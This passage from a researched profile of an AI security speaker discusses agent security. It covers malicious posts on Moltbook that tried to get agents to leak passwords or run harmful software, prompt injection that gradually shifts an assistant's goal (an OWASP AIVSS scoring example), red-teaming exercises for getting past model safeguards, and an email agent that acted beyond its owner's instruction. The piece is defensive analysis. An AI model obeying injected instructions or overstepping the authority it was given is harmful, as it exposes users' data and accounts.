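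Moltbook did cause harm, mostly of a more ordinary kind. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the posts and classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious, though it warns that the manipulative category may be too broad. The plainly malicious posts, which a security specialist checked, made up 1.48% of the total, or 3,378 posts. Many of these tried to steal passwords or get agents to run harmful software. According to the Tech Policy article, researchers at the security company Wiz also found 1.5 million exposed API keys in the site's infrastructure. Campbell had described this kind of unlocked back door six months earlier.

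These findings support his general case for testing whole systems better than they support his claims about collectives. Campbell and Knight write that intent is "often the wrong abstraction layer" for this kind of risk. But 10a Labs concludes that the main danger was malicious people exploiting agents built to trust what they read. The matrix has included hostile human intent since 2024. 10a Labs does agree with Campbell and Knight that instructions can spread between agents and lead to results that no one person controls.

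Campbell and Knight concede that Moltbook posed no immediate threat, because it had no connection to major financial systems, infrastructure or weapons. They reasonably present it as a preview, though that is much weaker than proof.

### Behaviour, authority and control

In his later talks, Campbell focuses more on where to put the defences than on classifying systems. In *The Illusion of Control*, he divides the problem into three layers. Behaviour is what the model says and whether it seems aligned. Authority is what the system is permitted to do, through its access, credentials and tools. Control is whatever enforces limits from outside the model. He argues that companies put most of their effort into behaviour, the least reliable of the three to secure.

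The bank could work on its assistant's behaviour by training it to refuse suspicious transfers. It could reduce the assistant's authority by letting it read transactions but not move money. If the assistant did need to move money, the bank could add a control, such as a separate program that holds each transfer until an employee approves it. Yue's written instruction to her email agent addressed only its behaviour and did not reduce its authority over the mailbox.

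Campbell says in *AI Security Isn't Broken. Our Mental Model Is* that agents inherit permissions nobody redesigned for them. An employee's account may have far more access than any one task needs. This does little harm while a sensible person uses the account, but an agent using it could misuse all of that access within minutes.

The advice is a form of least privilege, an old security principle that each user or program should get only the access it needs. Campbell's contribution is to apply it to agents and to put it ahead of work on the model's answers. Others think access is too simple a way to see the problem. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, according to SC Media, Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity compared privilege to a volume knob and agency to a mixing board with eight sliders. The sliders included trust and context, as well as behaviour, authority and control.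 Campbell also uses those last three terms, but they are common in the field, and nothing suggests that Hanson took them from him.

Campbell's own wording also varies between versions of a talk description. One version has "behavior, authority, and control", while the one on his Sessionize profile has "identity" instead of "authority". Identity usually means which account a system acts as, which is different from authority, although Campbell later writes in the profile that attackers target authority.

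That talk is about "offensive intelligence", which Campbell defines as the continuous practice of working out what adversaries could learn, abuse or automate through systems connected to AI, before real attackers do. He argues that attackers look for a path through a company's systems and that the model may be only one step on it. His October post put more emphasis on the model's behaviour. It is less clear that offensive intelligence differs from red teaming, since ordinary red teams already look for paths through a network and Campbell had said in October that AI red teaming should be continuous. The new term seems mostly to distinguish this work from testing chatbots, which is narrower.

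*Domain-Limited General Intelligence* is a more ambitious proposal about what developers should build. Campbell suggests a stopping point between today's narrow systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual work. A domain-limited system could generalise, but only within set boundaries and without open-ended agency. He thinks this may be the safest next step for AI.

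The boundary is hard to set. If it limits what the model knows, developers would need something like the unlearning method in the WMDP paper, which also removed useful knowledge and whose effects were reversed by retraining. If it limits what the system has the authority to do, a company could lift it by adding a tool. Some domains are also hard to contain, since a system that is very good at programming can write software for almost any other field. The abstract promises real-world examples but includes no test for whether a system has stayed within its domain.

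The only written versions of these three ideas appear to be talk abstracts. Campbell may have answered some of these objections in the talks, but there is no paper or specification that others could apply or test. The AI Risk Matrix, by contrast, has blog posts with definitions and examples.

### Schulhoff's attack on the AI security industry

Lifeboat also lists an essay by Campbell, *AI Security Isn't Bullshit. But We're Securing the Wrong Thing*. The title reads like a reply to Sander Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. Schulhoff, who ran a prompt injection competition called HackAPrompt that collected more than 600,000 attacks, argues that the industry mainly sells automated red teaming and guardrails, and that neither is much use to most customers. Automated red teaming always finds failures, because every current model has them. Guardrails look effective against a fixed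 list of old attacks but fail when attackers adapt, as Schulhoff found in work with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Judging by Campbell's title and his talks from the same period, he and Schulhoff agree on a good deal, including that companies spend too much effort on model outputs. Schulhoff recommends restricting an agent's access to data, running its code in isolation and testing the layer that connects the model to other software, measures that mostly fall under what Campbell calls authority and control.

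Schulhoff and Campbell disagree about how many companies have a problem. Schulhoff says deliberate attacks on the model are no concern in 99% of deployments. A chatbot with no access to data or tools can't do much for an attacker that a public chatbot couldn't, and he sees no point in red teaming the model itself unless you are the lab that built it. Campbell's October post calls adversarial testing "no longer optional" and recommends it at least quarterly for every system. They disagree partly because they define the problem differently. Schulhoff counts false or biased answers as safety or capability problems, whereas Campbell includes harmful answers that no attacker provoked.

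Both men had a commercial interest in red teaming. Scale offered it to businesses, and Schulhoff's essay ends by advertising his own courses and red teaming services. He gives no source for the 99% figure, but his example of the isolated chatbot is a good answer to the claim that low risk no longer exists. That example becomes less relevant as companies connect their chatbots to email, customer records and payments. Schulhoff himself expects people to get hurt or lose money as more capable agents come into use.

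## Public talks, government exercises and security standards

Campbell has made most of these arguments in conference talks. His Sessionize profile lists 26 events between June 2024 and August 2026, including five in March 2025, and the site gave him its "Most Active Speaker" badge for 2024 and 2025. The list omits some events, such as ODSC AI East 2026. It dates from June 2026, so the last two entries show only that he was scheduled to speak.

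### Talks and workshops

Campbell spoke at the hacker conference Summercon in July 2024 and had a second slot there in July 2026. He also appeared at two other hacker conferences, BSides Kraków in Poland in September 2024 and CackalackyCon in North Carolina in May 2025. His developer events include NVIDIA GTC in San Jose in March 2025 and a smaller one in October 2025 in Des Moines, where he had gone to university. His profile also lists appearances in June 2024, August 2025 and August 2026 at the AI Risk Summit, an event for security executives that shares its venue in Half Moon Bay with a forum for chief information security officers.

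Campbell seems to have given much the same talk to different audiences. His abstract for ProductWorld, a product management conference, in February 2025 has the same outline as his abstract for the AI DevSummit in May, though the wording differs. Both cover the origins of red teaming, its use on AI, and the layers a tester should examine, from an application's outer interface to the model's own algorithms. In February he claimed to have led the development of a record-size red teaming platform, probably the DEF CON one, but in May he claimed only to have worked on it.

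According to the profile, Campbell told the audience at the AI Infra Summit in San Francisco in September 2024 that companies need red teaming to find weaknesses before someone exploits them. His examples included AI systems that had produced harmful recipes and instructions for breaking the law. He now considers such failures, which are all in a model's output, the less interesting kind. In his 2026 abstract, he promises cases in which a harmless prompt sets off a chain of actions, or a user with few privileges gains more through an agent's tools. Speakers write abstracts before the event, so this is weaker evidence of a talk's content than the profile's past-tense account of the 2024 one. For the talks in between, Lifeboat directs readers to videos of AI Risk Summit sessions.

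Campbell also runs hands-on sessions. In one, described in Sessionize's *AI Red Teaming Room*, visitors spend 15 to 20 minutes on guided exercises, writing prompts to get past a model's safeguards or trigger outputs its developers did not intend. Scale's staff explain how to defend and evaluate the same systems. Visitors need no experience. DEF CON contestants had 50 minutes each. The shorter session can show visitors how easily a model fails, but it is too short to teach them how to test one. In Doha in September 2025, Campbell combined a workshop with a capture-the-flag contest, the format DEF CON had used.

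### Government briefings

Lifeboat's biography lists six engagements with governments and international bodies. Campbell's other biographies mention most of them too, often in grander terms.

| Date | Lifeboat's account | Other biographies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Discussed responsible AI deployment at the White House | "Briefed" the White House, or was "advising" it |
| January 2024 | Briefed members of the Congressional AI Caucus on security for businesses using AI | "Briefed the U.S. Congress" |
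| May 2024 | Presented at NATO headquarters in Brussels on AI security for allied nations | "Briefed" NATO, or was "advising" it |
| January 2025 | Led a red teaming workshop for lawmakers at the UK Parliament | "Briefed" Parliament |
| September 2025 | Led workshops at a conference of Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency in Doha | "Briefed" the agency |
| October 2025 | Led workshops at the Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security | "Briefed" Korea's AI safety institute, with no date or mention of the forum |

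All six rest on Campbell's own account. The wording in the last column comes from his biographies at Sessionize and WeAreDevelopers, but he writes the first and the second reads like a version of it, so neither is independent confirmation. Hosts often publish nothing about private briefings, so the lack of confirmation isn't a reason to disbelieve him. The White House visit is consistent with events that month, when the White House was backing the DEF CON event and Scale was supplying the software. He also lists the Doha workshop separately among his talks and names the conference.

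Lifeboat's versions are safer to rely on because they are more specific and claim less. A caucus is an informal group of members of Congress who share an interest, so a briefing for some of them is much smaller than a briefing for Congress. "Advising" NATO suggests a continuing role, but Lifeboat describes one presentation.

### The CISA exercise at Scale's headquarters

In September 2024, Scale hosted an exercise on AI security incidents for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the outside evidence for this event is much better. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a real emergency talk through an invented one together. An organiser reveals the story in stages, and at each stage the participants explain what they would do and whom they would tell. Nobody attacks a real system. It is an inexpensive way to discover, for example, that two companies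 each expected the other to raise the alarm.

CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. The first, on 13 June 2024, involved more than 50 AI experts, according to Akin's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). CyberScoop reported that it lasted four hours. The participants included Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and CISA quoted Alex Levinson on behalf of Scale AI. Clayton Romans, an official at the partnership, told CyberScoop that part of the work was agreeing on vocabulary with companies new to the field. An "AI incident" might mean an attack on an AI system or a threat to something an AI had created.

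CISA used the second exercise, at Scale's San Francisco headquarters, to test a draft of its playbook for handling AI incidents, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own systems tested the draft. Scale AI put attendance at more than 90 experts from the US government, finance, technology and the leading AI companies.

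Lifeboat's biography puts the attendance at about 150, but that is almost certainly the total for both exercises. More than 50 people attended the first and more than 90 attended the second. Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, used the same number for the two combined in the agency's announcement of the finished playbook.

The playbook came out in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with it. Lucas wrote in *Thoughts*, a blog post about the exercise, that CISA had run it very well but that "information sharing" was too broad a goal. He wanted organisers to ask what each party lacks, because that would show why it might take part. The criticism is fair, because a company that reports its own failure risks its reputation and needs to expect something in return.

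According to Campbell's 2025 AI DevSummit biography, he participated in the exercise. Neither Scale's article about the day nor CISA's announcement of the playbook names him. He very probably took part, since he worked on AI red teaming for Scale, which hosted the exercise, but he was one of about 150 people whose comments shaped the playbook.

### AIVSS: a severity score for agents

Campbell is a founding member of the OWASP project that produces the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). OWASP is a nonprofit security group known for its lists of common software flaws. Unlike the AI Risk Matrix, AIVSS has scores. It builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate flaws from 0 to 10.

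The idea is that an agent can make an ordinary flaw worse. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that exposes a database. In a passive reporting tool this is dangerous, but an agent might read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. To measure the difference, an assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. These include how far it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions and whether it can modify itself. Version 0.8 then uses two formulas:

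uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the difference between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the agent's abilities add part of that difference to the score. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

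In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift the goal of an online assistant little by little, until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting anyone. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the direct damage is small. The ten factors add up to 6.5, a demonstration exists and there are no effective defences:

uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

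AIVSS score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.1

That moves the flaw from "low" to "high", a band that starts at 7.0. OWASP says that when most of a score comes from the uplift, patching the flaw will not help much. It recommends restricting the agent instead, by cutting its autonomy, tools or memory. Campbell's advice about authority and control is similar, and with OWASP's scoring a company can calculate the effect of such restrictions.

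The result is less precise than it looks, because two careful assessors could disagree by half a point on one factor and put the same flaw in different bands. The example gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goal. OWASP's scoring guide reserves 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or run code they have written, and gives 0.5 to agents that can change only their own prompts and settings. The assistant looks closer to the second description. Scoring it 0.5 would lower the total to 6.7, which is "medium".

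The mitigation factor has an even larger effect. It multiplies the whole score, so a flaw with strong defences can never score above 6.7 or rate as high or critical, whatever the agent controls. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong defences as provisional and wants data from real deployments to adjust it. Without defences, scores cluster near the top. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples rate as critical, compared with three under CVSS alone. Some clustering is natural because the examples are meant to show serious risks, but OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, so a company with seven critical findings still has to decide which to fix first. OWASP is working on a decision-tree method to go with the scores, which could help.

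Campbell's membership in AIVSS is one of the few claims in his biographies that an outside source confirms. OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool* lists him among the project's 52 founding members. Huang, who leads the project, published a separate list of key contributors and reviewers for version 0.5 in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*. Many founding members are on that list, but Campbell is not. He may still have contributed, since the project claimed more than 100 contributors and Huang named only some of them.

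The project had aimed to release version 1.0 in time for the RSA Conference, a large security event, in March 2026. It instead released version 0.8 on 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Version 0.8 still appears to be the latest.

### AIUC-1: a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for certifying a whole AI agent, unlike AIVSS, which rates a single flaw. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. Its more than 50 requirements cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

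A company first chooses which agents to certify, usually starting with the riskiest. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC then collects the company's policies, technical documents and test procedures, identifies gaps and helps to close them, and most organisations finish in four to eight weeks. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for this work, says an accredited auditor must examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs. BSI, another auditor, also describes checking governance and operating procedures. According to Schellman, AIUC's audit partner, AIUC itself runs the technical tests, using thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats these tests every quarter, and the full audit is annual.

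That check is more demanding than a questionnaire, and it includes red teaming of the kind Campbell recommends. But as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the same company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, whose income came from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That incentive applies only to agents that AIUC also insures, and only to losses it bears itself. Zeltser also notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a vendor can decide how much of its product the certificate covers.

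In October 2026, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AIUC had joined with the American accountants' body AICPA to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect data. Its involvement would answer part of Zeltser's objection if AICPA gained some authority over the auditors.

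Campbell's Lifeboat biography calls him a founding member of the AIUC-1 consortium, and his Sessionize biography calls him a "core member". Neither explains what he did in the consortium. According to Sensiba, it has more than 250 security leaders, so membership alone is weak evidence of influence over the standard's text. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so a buyer needs to know a certificate's date as well as its scope.

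The two projects are also closely connected, so Campbell's two memberships overlap much more than his biographies suggest. AIVSS 0.8 came with a guide that matches its risks to AIUC-1's requirements, and Emil Bender Lassen, who leads the standard at AIUC-1, sits on the AIVSS review board.
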